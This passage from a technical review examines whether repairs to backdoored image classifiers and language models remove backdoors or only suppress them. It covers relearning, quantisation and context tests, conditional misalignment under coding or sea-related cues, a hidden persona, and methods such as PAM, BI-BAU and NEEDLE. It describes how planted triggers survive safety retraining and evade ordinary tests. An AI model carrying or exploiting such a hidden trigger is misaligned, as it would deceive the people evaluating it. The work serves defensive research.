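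They called this a "backdoor sequela", a side effect of the repair. A simpler explanation is that the repairs left part of the backdoor in place. If fine-tuning had removed it, the network should have taken about as long as the clean one to learn the backdoor.

Neither this study nor the later ones rule out the possibility that further training makes a network quicker to learn any new trigger, whether or not it ever had a backdoor. A clean network that had been through the same repair would therefore be a better reference than one left alone. Exact purification makes this explanation less likely, because it also involves further training but doesn't cause rapid relearning.

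Super-fine-tuning did better than some other methods. When 0.1% of the images had the patch, the attack success rate after three epochs was 2.3% in the super-fine-tuned network, compared with 76.3% after a method called ABL. The title's claim is fair if it means stopping a backdoor, but the paper's results are evidence against it if it means removing one.

### The path between the old weights and the new

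Min and colleagues explain the results by how far each repair moves the network from its backdoored state. Let *W₀* be all the weights of the backdoored network and *W₁* those of the repaired one. Mixing the two gives a series of networks along a straight line:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At *t* = 1 this is the repaired network, and at *t* = 0 it is the backdoored one. The researchers built networks at points along the line and measured each one's attack success rate.

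With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate had recovered by more than 20% by the time *t* fell below 0.5. With exact purification, it was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor stayed inactive until *t* fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed as *t* fell, so a defender without the trigger would see no difference between these repairs.

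The proposed explanation is that a few relearning steps can return a network to the backdoored region only if that region is close. The measurements alone don't prove this, because relearning doesn't have to follow the straight line.

Distance along the line also doesn't measure how completely a repair removed the backdoor. In the invented model from the first section, the log-odds of the planted reply on triggered prompts were 12 − 6, where 12 was the weight on the trigger. Three hypothetical repairs change this weight to 3, 0 and −18. The table shows how often the planted reply appears at points along the line for each repair.

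| Weight on the trigger after the repair | t = 1 | t = 0.8 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (partly repaired) | 4.7% | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| 0 (same as a clean network) | 0.2% | 2.7% | 50% | 97% |
| −18 (overcorrected) | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.01% | 50% |

The overcorrected network looks best on this measure, even though its trigger now pushes strongly against the planted reply, which wouldn't happen in a clean network. Real networks aren't this simple, and exact purification probably didn't overcorrect much, since it ended the relearning test close to the clean network. Still, the path can be used to detect a repair that stopped too soon, not to confirm that the repaired network matches a clean one.

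### Why reconstructed triggers fall short

Exact purification and BTI-DBF work similarly, but exact purification uses the real trigger and BTI-DBF uses a reconstructed one. After relearning, the average attack success rate was 2.2% for exact purification and 92.1% for BTI-DBF.

A search for a trigger can stop once it finds a pattern that produces the attacker's target class, but that pattern may contain only some of the features the network learned to respond to. Min and colleagues conclude that current reconstructions don't recover all of these features. Retraining is unlikely to change the weights that respond to the missing ones.

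To see how this leads to fast relearning, suppose the weight of 12 in the invented model comes from three features of the trigger worth 4 each, and the reconstruction contains only two of them. Retraining sets those two weights to zero and leaves the third, so the real trigger now gives log-odds of 4 − 6 = −2, and the planted reply appears 12% of the time, down from 99.8%. If brief relearning then adds 3 to the log-odds in every network, the repaired network's log-odds rise to 1, a 73% chance of the planted reply, while a clean network's rise from −6 to −3, a 4.7% chance.

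Even a test with the real trigger may miss a surviving backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) retrained image classifiers on correctly labeled images containing the original trigger. The trigger's attack success rate fell close to chance for most backdoors, but other patterns, found by a search, often still produced the attacker's target class. The researchers take this as evidence that the backdoor had survived.

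That conclusion also needs a comparison with a clean network, one that never had a backdoor. Specially chosen changes to a picture can fool clean networks, and Min and colleagues found that an early version of their search for inputs that reactivate a backdoor worked on clean networks too. If the search used by Abad and colleagues succeeds as often on a clean network, the surviving patterns reveal an ordinary weakness of image classifiers rather than a leftover backdoor.

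### Path-Aware Minimization

If ordinary repairs stop too close to the backdoored network, a defender can try to push further. Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization, or PAM, to do this without the real trigger. It uses clean images together with images that contain a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Training starts from the backdoored weights *W₀*, and each step updates the current weights *W*:

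1. Find the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, *W₀* − *W*.
2. Make a temporary network by moving a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the temporary network on a batch of images.
4. Use that gradient to update *W*, then discard the temporary network.

(On the first step *W* and *W₀* are identical and there is no direction, so the procedure needs one ordinary update to get going.)

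The temporary network is closer to the backdoored one, so it responds more strongly to the trigger and makes larger errors on the triggered images. Its gradient therefore still counteracts the backdoor after the current network has stopped making those errors. In an ordinary repair, most of this effect disappears as soon as the attack success rate is low.

The table compares PAM with BTI-DBF, which uses the same kind of reconstructed trigger. All figures are attack success rates, averaged over four backdoors for CIFAR-10 and three for the other datasets.

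| Dataset and network | Clean, after relearning | Exact purification, after | BTI-DBF, after | PAM, before | PAM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 92.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.6% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 3.1% | 2.2% | 68.1% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 58.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 61.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

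PAM comes close to the clean network in most rows, which is better evidence for the path explanation than the measurements along the line. The direction of the weight shift matters too. When the researchers combined BTI-DBF with a general method that also calculates gradients at shifted weights, but doesn't aim the shift at the backdoored network, the average after relearning was 96.5%.

PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. The size of the shift, ρ, controls the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to relearning. For the Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate after relearning from 33.3% to 2.7%, but also reduced accuracy before relearning from 94.0% to 93.3%. The published CIFAR-10 results used a ρ of 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't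 know the attack couldn't match ρ to it in this way. The researchers suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy on ordinary images stays above a set limit, such as 92%, which a defender can measure without the trigger.

### BI-BAU and a repair that opposes the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues work out how the weights should change from their definition of complete backdoor unlearning, which requires the repaired network to match a clean one on triggered and ordinary inputs. They assume that the network behaves almost linearly, so a small weight change Δθ changes the output for input *x* by ∇f(x) · Δθ, where ∇f(x) measures how sensitive that output is to each weight.

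Let *b* be the change in the weights that planted the backdoor and *u* the change made by the repair. The repaired network matches the clean one if the two changes cancel:

∇f(x) · (b + u) = 0, for triggered and ordinary inputs

A typical backdoor barely affects ordinary inputs, so ∇f(x) · b is about zero for them. The repair must also leave ordinary inputs unaffected, while undoing the backdoor's effect on triggered inputs. The obvious solution is u = −b. In the paper's terms, the corrective task should oppose the backdoor task and be orthogonal to the clean task, meaning that training on it doesn't interfere with performance on ordinary inputs.

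The paper calls this condition necessary, but the equation only makes it sufficient. Any *u* whose combined effect with *b* is zero on the inputs considered also satisfies the equation, even if much of *b* remains. Repair B in the first section cancelled the backdoor on familiar prompts in this way. The condition is a good target for a repair, but matching outputs on a limited set of inputs don't prove that a repair has met it.

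A defender knows neither *b* nor the clean network, so the method, BI-BAU, approximates both. It alternates between two stages:

1. Make small changes to clean images so that the backdoored network misclassifies them but they keep their original content. The network under repair stands in for the unknown clean network. A further term favours changes that affect the network's internal features in the way the backdoor seems to.
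2. Train the network to classify the changed images correctly. Extra terms discourage changes to weights that matter for ordinary images and encourage changes to those that matter for the altered ones.

Only one of the two versions needs the attacker's target class. The table gives averages over the ten backdoors on CIFAR-10 for the version that doesn't.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate before relearning | After relearning |
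|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | not tested |
| Exact purification | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |

BI-BAU and exact purification have similar averages, but BI-BAU did much better on Refool (11.6%) and ISSBA (7.0%) and worse on the other eight backdoors, where it averaged 13.3% against 0.4% for exact purification. BI-BAU seems to weaken every backdoor considerably but to remove few of them as thoroughly as purification with the real trigger can.

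PAM did poorly here partly because it depends on reconstructed triggers. Zhu and colleagues point out that BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers badly when the backdoor overlaps with ordinary features, and PAM did worst on such backdoors. But this doesn't explain the result for the simple BadNets patch, which returned to 58.1% after PAM in their test and to 3.9% in the 2024 study.

Removing parts of BI-BAU shows which of them make the repair last. On four of the backdoors, the version without the extra terms left an attack success rate of 5.3%, which relearning raised to 65.7%. Adding only the terms that target the backdoor kept the rate after relearning to 6.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. Adding the terms that protect ordinary performance as well recovered 3.3 points of accuracy without weakening the repair. The two halves of the condition therefore have roughly the effects expected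 from the theory.

The method worked less well when the two tasks overlapped. In tests with backdoors designed to share features with ordinary images, relearning raised the attack success rate to only 7.7%, but the repair had already reduced clean accuracy from about 92% to 75%. On a vision transformer, a larger kind of image network, the BadNets patch's success rate after relearning was 55.0% with the version of BI-BAU that doesn't need the target class and 0.8% with the version that does.

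### Relearning tests on language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, most of them small. Zhu and colleagues also repaired CLIP models, but they have not adapted BI-BAU to language models.

Even a clean large language model can learn a simple trigger from few examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of clean and poisoned data, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and their share of the data mattered much less. Diluting the triggered examples with ordinary text therefore won't do much to keep a relearning test from teaching the backdoor to a clean model. The 1% limit doesn't carry over easily either, because if an attacker needed only 250 documents, the tester could use only two. It is more reliable to train the clean model on increasing numbers of triggered examples, find the point where it starts to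 learn the backdoor, and test the repaired model with fewer examples than that.

Research on removing knowledge from language models offers a way to test for remaining knowledge without teaching the model the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes a model that scored 29.9% on hazardous biology questions after being trained to forget the subject. Training on just five examples from the material it was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught it that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.

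*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar test in which the model relearned two of five forgotten topics and then answered questions on the other three. It got 3 of 60 right after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so it recovered little beyond what it was retaught. A tester could adapt this to a backdoor by teaching the trigger on one kind of task and measuring it on others. The tester would still need to train a clean model the same way, because it may also apply a newly learned trigger more widely than its examples.

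### Running the test without the trigger or a clean model

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can run the relearning test only on backdoors they have planted themselves. It is most useful to plant several kinds of backdoor in similar models, try each repair on them, and choose the one that best resists relearning. The test models should be as close as possible to the suspect one, because ANP and PAM performed so differently in the two image studies.

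A defender who knows the trigger may still lack a clean reference model. They can instead teach a copy of the repaired model a new trigger of the same type, using the same number of examples, and compare how quickly the model learns the old and new triggers. If it learns the old trigger much faster, part of the old backdoor is probably still there. Similar speeds don't rule this out, because different backdoors can share parts of a network, and whatever is left of the old one could also help the model learn the new one faster.

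## Testing in other contexts and after further changes to the model

The relearning test retrains the model on the trigger. A tester can also try different prompts on the unchanged model, or change the model in ways that users would anyway, such as fine-tuning it for a new task or compressing it. Both kinds of test have exposed behaviour that seemed to be gone, though in most cases the behaviour was not a backdoor.

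Retraining may teach a model to behave well only in situations like the retraining examples, as repair B in the first section did, so the test has to use different situations.

### Changing one thing at a time

1. List what the retraining examples have in common. They might all be short English questions with plain-text answers and no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation).
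2. Choose some questions that the repaired model answers well, and collect several hundred answers.
3. Change one feature of the prompts, keep the rest the same, and collect as many answers again.
4. Give the same prompts to a clean reference model.
5. For each version, compare the two models' rates of bad answers.

| Feature | Original | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | How to make money quickly | How to make money quickly in shipping |
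| Output format | Plain text | Text inside a Python string |
| System prompt | None | An instruction to be truthful |
| Language | Everyday English | French, or formal English |
| Persona | None | The model plays a character |

Language and formality are on the list because Huang and colleagues planted working backdoors that responded to French, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or bureaucratic wording.

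The clean model is needed for comparison because some changes make any model answer worse. If both models give more bad answers when playing a villain, that increase isn't evidence of whether the repair worked.

A defender who knows the trigger should run every version with and without it. A defender who doesn't know it can run only the versions without it, and will find the backdoor only if a change happens to resemble the trigger. Changing one feature at a time also misses triggers that need two conditions together. If each of five features has five alternatives to its original value, there are 25 single changes but 7,776 combinations.

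### Conditional misalignment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on retrained models. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tried to repair them with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chat examples. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset and the replies from GPT-4.1. The researchers tested each amount separately, with three random seeds.

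The researchers asked the models eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to put its answer in a template as a Python string. Another model graded the answers.

More chat examples meant fewer misaligned answers. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o passed the ordinary test, with a misalignment rate that the paper gives in different places as near zero, 0.1% and 0%. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without any of this training.

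A rate of 0.41% is about one answer in 240, which a small test can easily miss. A tester who collected 100 answers would see no misaligned ones 66% of the time, compared with about 4% of the time for 800 answers. The choice of questions also matters, because the misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples, and when the chat prompts came from Alpaca instead. Other coding cues also raised the rate, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

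Dubiński and colleagues also cite a larger effect in a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. Someone who repairs an agent with chat examples should therefore test it on tasks that involve using tools.

### Bad examples mixed with good ones

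Dubiński and colleagues found much higher rates when they mixed the insecure code with the chat examples in a single training run. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

A second experiment used good and bad examples that looked alike. The researchers made a set of recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They trained GPT-4o on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes, then asked it pairs of questions that differed only in a reference to fish or the sea:

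| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions was a request for a recipe, so the model had linked the sea with harmful behaviour in general. It did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so that test did not reveal the problem either. The split was less clear in GPT-4.1, which also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

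A tester may not be able to guess which cues trigger a hidden behavior. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, the trained models almost never said they were Hitler. They said it nearly every time with the original prompt, and often with one that told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

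### How far the comparison with a backdoor goes

Like backdoored models, these models pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a certain feature appears in the prompt. The misbehaviour is also broad. A coding cue makes the model write insecure code and also changes its answers about people and politics.

But nobody planted these triggers. The models learned them because the bad examples shared a context that the good ones lacked. Several kinds of coding prompt trigger the behavior to different degrees, whereas the tag in the sleeper-agent models had to be exact and worked every time.

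Ordinary retraining also had much more effect here than in the sleeper-agent experiments, where training on good replies often left the trigger working. Models trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the coding prompt, compared with 0.41% after separate training on 10,000 chat examples. The two procedures differ, but the later training clearly weakened the behaviour even when the cue was present.

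The results therefore show that passing a test of ordinary questions is weak evidence of a repair, but they don't measure how often retraining leaves a planted backdoor in place.

### Putting more contexts into the examples

If good behaviour depends on the context of the examples, more varied examples should help. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it on bad security, legal or medical advice and mixed in safe examples equal to 20% of that data. They tested the model by putting a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field before general questions.

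In some runs, half of the safe examples were copies of the other half, with the same answers but a sentence about a situation added to the prompt. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers when the test question included a cue from the field of the bad advice.

| Safe examples mixed in | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary safe examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
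| Half with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a sentence from the bad-advice prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Copies without an added sentence didn't help, so the improvement came from the contexts. Sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement, which is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know what the bad data looked like. However, Mai and Kaczér added the safe examples during the harmful training, so the method is untested as a later repair. The method was also designed to leave the narrow behaviour in place, and the model still gave bad advice at least 92% of the time when asked directly for advice in the field.

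Their test included a control, a sentence about an unrelated everyday subject. With ordinary safe examples, the legal model gave misaligned answers 1.7% of the time after the everyday sentence and 41.9% after the legal one, so the subject of the sentence caused nearly all of the effect. The medical model gave misaligned answers 11.7% of the time after the everyday sentence and 58.2% after the medical one. Without the control, a tester would have attributed the full 58.2% to the medical cue.

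Mai and Kaczér warn that a low failure rate with their cues doesn't show that a model is safe. If a model gives 800 answers without a failure, its true failure rate in the tested contexts could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The result puts no upper limit on the rate in untested contexts.

### More fine-tuning after the repair

A model that passes the tests in every context can also change when its users fine-tune it. Fine-tuning returned the pirate-trained Llama models to normal speech, for example, and their backdoor came back. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning copies of the repaired and clean models on the same ordinary tasks and repeating the tests on both. Testing at several points during fine-tuning is better than testing only at the end, because in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* the planted reply sometimes disappeared and came back within one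 training run.

*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on code removed backdoors that made a model output a fixed key, even though the new data did not include correct responses to the triggered prompts. But the test counted only exact copies of the key, so a model that still produced most of it would have passed.

Similarly, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low misalignment after most kinds of corrective training, even when the good examples came from a different task than the bad ones. This is evidence that repairs can carry over between topics. However, the tests used broad questions, and Dubiński and colleagues' models also passed questions of this kind.

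Differences between datasets can make a repair look more durable than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it stayed repaired through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Answer length is therefore another feature to vary when testing a repair.

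As in the relearning test, the speed at which misalignment returns is more informative than whether it returns. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that only a few steps of harmful training brought misalignment back in realigned models.

### Compressing the repaired model

Companies often compress a model before they release it, to save memory and computing time. Quantisation does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a limited number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the basic formula for a weight *w* and *N* bits:

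Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight) ÷ 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. The step Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. If a repair moves a weight from 5 to 8, both values round to 0 with 4 bits, so the change disappears. With 8 bits they round to about 4.7 and 7.8, so the change survives. A small change can survive 4-bit rounding if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, a move from 12 to 13 crosses the boundary at 12.5. If the weights are evenly spread, a change of 3 crosses a boundary about 12% of the time.

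If a repair consists of many small changes, quantisation can undo most of them and leave a model close to the quantised original. This would restore the backdoor only if the backdoor itself survives the rounding. That seems likely, because *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that unrepaired backdoors kept attack success rates above 90% at every precision tested.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on models trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the training method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. GA and NPO are two ways of training a model to forget, here combined with training to preserve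 its other abilities.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Clean reference, trained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| After GA | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| After NPO | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Quantisation hardly changed the clean model's score, so it doesn't create this knowledge. The knowledge must still have been in the weights of the GA and NPO models. The NPO model's score of 0.4 at full precision was already suspicious, since a model not trained on the books would score about 14. Quantisation to 8 bits changed little, with scores of 12.4 for GA and 0.9 for NPO.

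Other researchers have since repeated the 4-bit result. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found it in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, again with little change at 8 bits. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) used the same model and several random seeds. The score for recalling news articles rose from 0 to between 26 and 31 after one kind of 4-bit quantisation, but by less than 1.4 points if training had kept a more precise, 32-bit copy of the weights. Whether a repair passes this test can therefore depend on how the training software stores the weights.

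Larger weight changes survive rounding better. When Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network, the NPO model still scored 0 on the books after 4-bit quantisation, though its other abilities got somewhat worse. The knowledge may still have been there, because a large change can suppress a behaviour just as a small one can. If the repaired model fails a quantisation test that the clean model passes, that is strong evidence of suppression, but a pass shows only that the repair survives rounding.

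### The retrained DeepSeek model

These experiments concern forgotten text. R1-1776 is a case closer to a backdoor. The company Perplexity made it by retraining the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss topics censored in China. According to the *R1 1776* model card, Perplexity tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human and automated graders.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a 70-billion-parameter version. They started the model's reasoning with words such as "I know that", had it list sensitive topics, and then checked whether it refused requests about each one. After 8-bit quantisation, it refused ten groups of topics that it discussed at its normal 16-bit precision. For example, when asked about the events of 1989 in Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit model described the protests, but the 8-bit model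 declined to answer.

The refusal came without any reasoning and used the same stock apology that Rager and colleagues had seen in the DeepSeek model before Perplexity's retraining. This suggests that the old behaviour had returned, since general damage from rounding would be unlikely to reproduce it. The researchers saw similar refusals in Perplexity's online service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service was running a quantised version. The company had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

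No one seems to have independently repeated this comparison, and the 8-bit result is unusual, since the forgetting experiments showed little change at that precision. One suggestion in *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, an online discussion, is that the retraining changed the weights by less than a rounding step. Another is that quantisation moved the model back towards the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trained R1. The second explanation doesn't fit the 70-billion-parameter version, a retrained Llama model that doesn't contain R1's weights.

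Rager and colleagues recommend auditing the exact version that users will run, but testing only that version can miss a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots*, a detection method called Neural Cleanse found the backdoors in both full-precision networks but missed them after 8-bit quantisation. A defender should therefore run detection tools on the full-precision model and behavioural tests on both the full-precision and quantised versions.

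## Looking for traces inside the network

A suppressed backdoor is still in the network, so a tester can look for it in the network's internal activity or weights. Several tools have found apparent leftovers in networks that pass the usual test. But a tester can conclude little about the repair from a leftover without showing that it can still change what the network does.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

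Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed a score for how much of a backdoor remains in a repaired image classifier. Calculating it takes the backdoored network, the repaired network, a clean network and images with the real trigger:

1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons that respond to the trigger, using their trigger-activated change.
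2. Record the activity of those neurons on the triggered images. Do the same for the neurons in the same positions in the repaired and clean networks.
3. In each layer, measure how similar the repaired network's activity is to the backdoored network's, and how similar the clean network's is. The measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which images the two sets of neurons treat as alike. It is 1 for identical activity.
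4. Rescale each layer's result so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, then average over the layers.

With *S* for similarity to the backdoored network, the rescaling is:

layer score = (S_repaired − S_clean) ÷ (1 − S_clean)

Suppose the repaired network's similarity in one layer is 0.80 and the clean network's is 0.30. The score is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.71, so by this measure the layer is still much closer to the backdoored network than to the clean one. If a second layer has a similarity of 0.35 and the same clean value, it scores 0.07. The average of the two scores, 0.39, doesn't show that nearly all of the trace is in the first layer.

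Zhu, Liang and Wu compared six repairs on networks with seven kinds of backdoor. The coefficient often stayed high after the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. Two of the repairs, FST and SAU, left average attack success rates of 2.4% and 2.1% on CIFAR-10, but FST had a notably high coefficient and SAU a relatively low one. The researchers attribute this difference to how the repairs work. FST resets the network's final layer, which cuts the backdoor off from the output but leaves activity in earlier layers mostly unchanged. SAU trains the network on images altered to cause errors, which changes that activity more.

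Altered versions of the trigger could still work on many of the repaired networks, usually more easily where the coefficient was higher. But they also worked on clean networks, with an average success rate of 61.7%, compared with 79.3% on repaired ones. Much of their success on repaired networks is therefore not evidence of a leftover backdoor.

### What the coefficient can get wrong

The repaired network started from the backdoored network's weights, so the two share many features unrelated to the backdoor. A clean network trained from different random weights arranges its neurons differently, so neurons in the same positions may have unrelated functions. Both facts can raise the score of any repaired network. A tester could estimate the effect by scoring a network after exact purification, which in most cases resists relearning the backdoor.

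The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If the clean network's similarity in some layer is already 0.95, a repaired network with 0.97 scores 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40.

A low score can mislead too. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, the 2026 paper on the BI-BAU repair, uses an extended version of the coefficient to check whether that repair achieves "complete unlearning". But the coefficient measures how far a network has moved from the backdoored one, which doesn't show how close it is to a clean one. A network with scrambled weights would also score low. I-BAU was among the repairs with lower coefficients in the 2024 study, yet the backdoors in networks it had repaired came back almost completely in the relearning tests by Min and colleagues. The two studies used different networks, so their results don't directly contradict each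 other, but a low coefficient can't replace a relearning test.

### The same comparison in language models

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean and a backdoored language model on the same triggered prompts. It first passes one layer's activity through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses the activity as a small number of active features from a large set. For each feature *i*, it then calculates the average shift:

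shift_i = average over triggered prompts of [feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model]

Both models receive the same text, so the subtraction cancels the effects that text would have on any model. The features with the largest shifts are the candidates for the backdoor. A tester could recalculate the shifts with the repaired model in place of the backdoored one to see whether those features have returned to their clean values.

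Auditors can also look for traces in individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

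### Backdoors along a single direction

A layer's activity at one position in a text is a list of a few thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that a language-model backdoor can lie largely along one direction in each layer.

To find the direction, they took 100 prompts and a triggered copy of each, and averaged the layer's activity over the words of the replies. Subtracting the average without the trigger from the average with it gives the direction. (They also take out the part that points the same way as ordinary activity.) Let *b* be this direction, scaled to length 1, and *W* a matrix through which the layer adds to the model's activity. The simplest edit is:

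W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix can no longer add anything along *b*. The edit requires the trigger but no training examples.

Kim and colleagues deleted one direction from each of layers 12 to 34 in two 4-billion-parameter models that insulted the user when a prompt contained "BadMagic". The attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. If the backdoor had been spread over many unrelated directions, deleting one per layer should have had much less effect.

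The edit also raised the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14.0 percentage points in Gemma and 12.8 in Qwen, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the models use to refuse such requests. The table shows this overlap as a cosine similarity averaged over the edited layers, with Gemma's figure first in each cell and Qwen's second.

| Planted behaviour | Overlap with the main refusal direction | Overlap with four refusal directions together |
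|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 |
| Writing a fixed key into code | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 |

Squaring a similarity gives the share of the backdoor direction that lies within the refusal directions. For the insult in Gemma, that share is 0.40², or 16%. A random direction in a space of this size would have a similarity of about 0.04 with the four refusal directions, so even the code backdoor overlaps with them more than a random direction would. But the overlap is large only for the other two behaviours, and a backdoor that makes a model refuse should resemble refusal anyway.

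The full method, NEEDLE, deletes the backdoor direction while keeping what each layer writes along the four refusal directions. It then corrects the small errors that build up from layer to layer. For the insult backdoor, this cut the rise in harmful answers to 5.8 points in Gemma and 4.0 in Qwen. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate after NEEDLE was 1.7% in Gemma and 5.0% in Qwen. NEEDLE did worst on the backdoor that refuses ordinary requests, where the rate was as high as 15.5% in Qwen, because it has to delete and preserve nearly the same thing.

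Kim and colleagues planted most of the backdoors with LoRA, which limits how the weights can change and might have produced a single direction for that reason. They therefore also planted the insult backdoor by training all the weights, and NEEDLE still reduced the attack success rate to 5.0% in Gemma and 2.0% in Qwen.

It is still unclear whether NEEDLE removes a backdoor or suppresses it. The edit does not change the first 11 layers, so they may still detect the trigger. Kim and colleagues list relearning and further fine-tuning as tests for future work.

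### Checking the direction after retraining

A defender who knows the trigger can use the direction to evaluate a different repair, such as corrective retraining. The check has two parts because retraining may stop the network from detecting the trigger, or may only stop the detected trigger from changing the output.

The first half measures whether the trigger still moves the activity along *b*:

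1. Calculate *b* in the suspect model before the repair.
2. Run the repaired model on the same prompts with and without the trigger, followed by the same reply text. Kim and colleagues used identical replies for their refusal backdoor, because otherwise the difference mostly reflects what the model is writing.
3. Measure how far the trigger shifts the activity along *b*, compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

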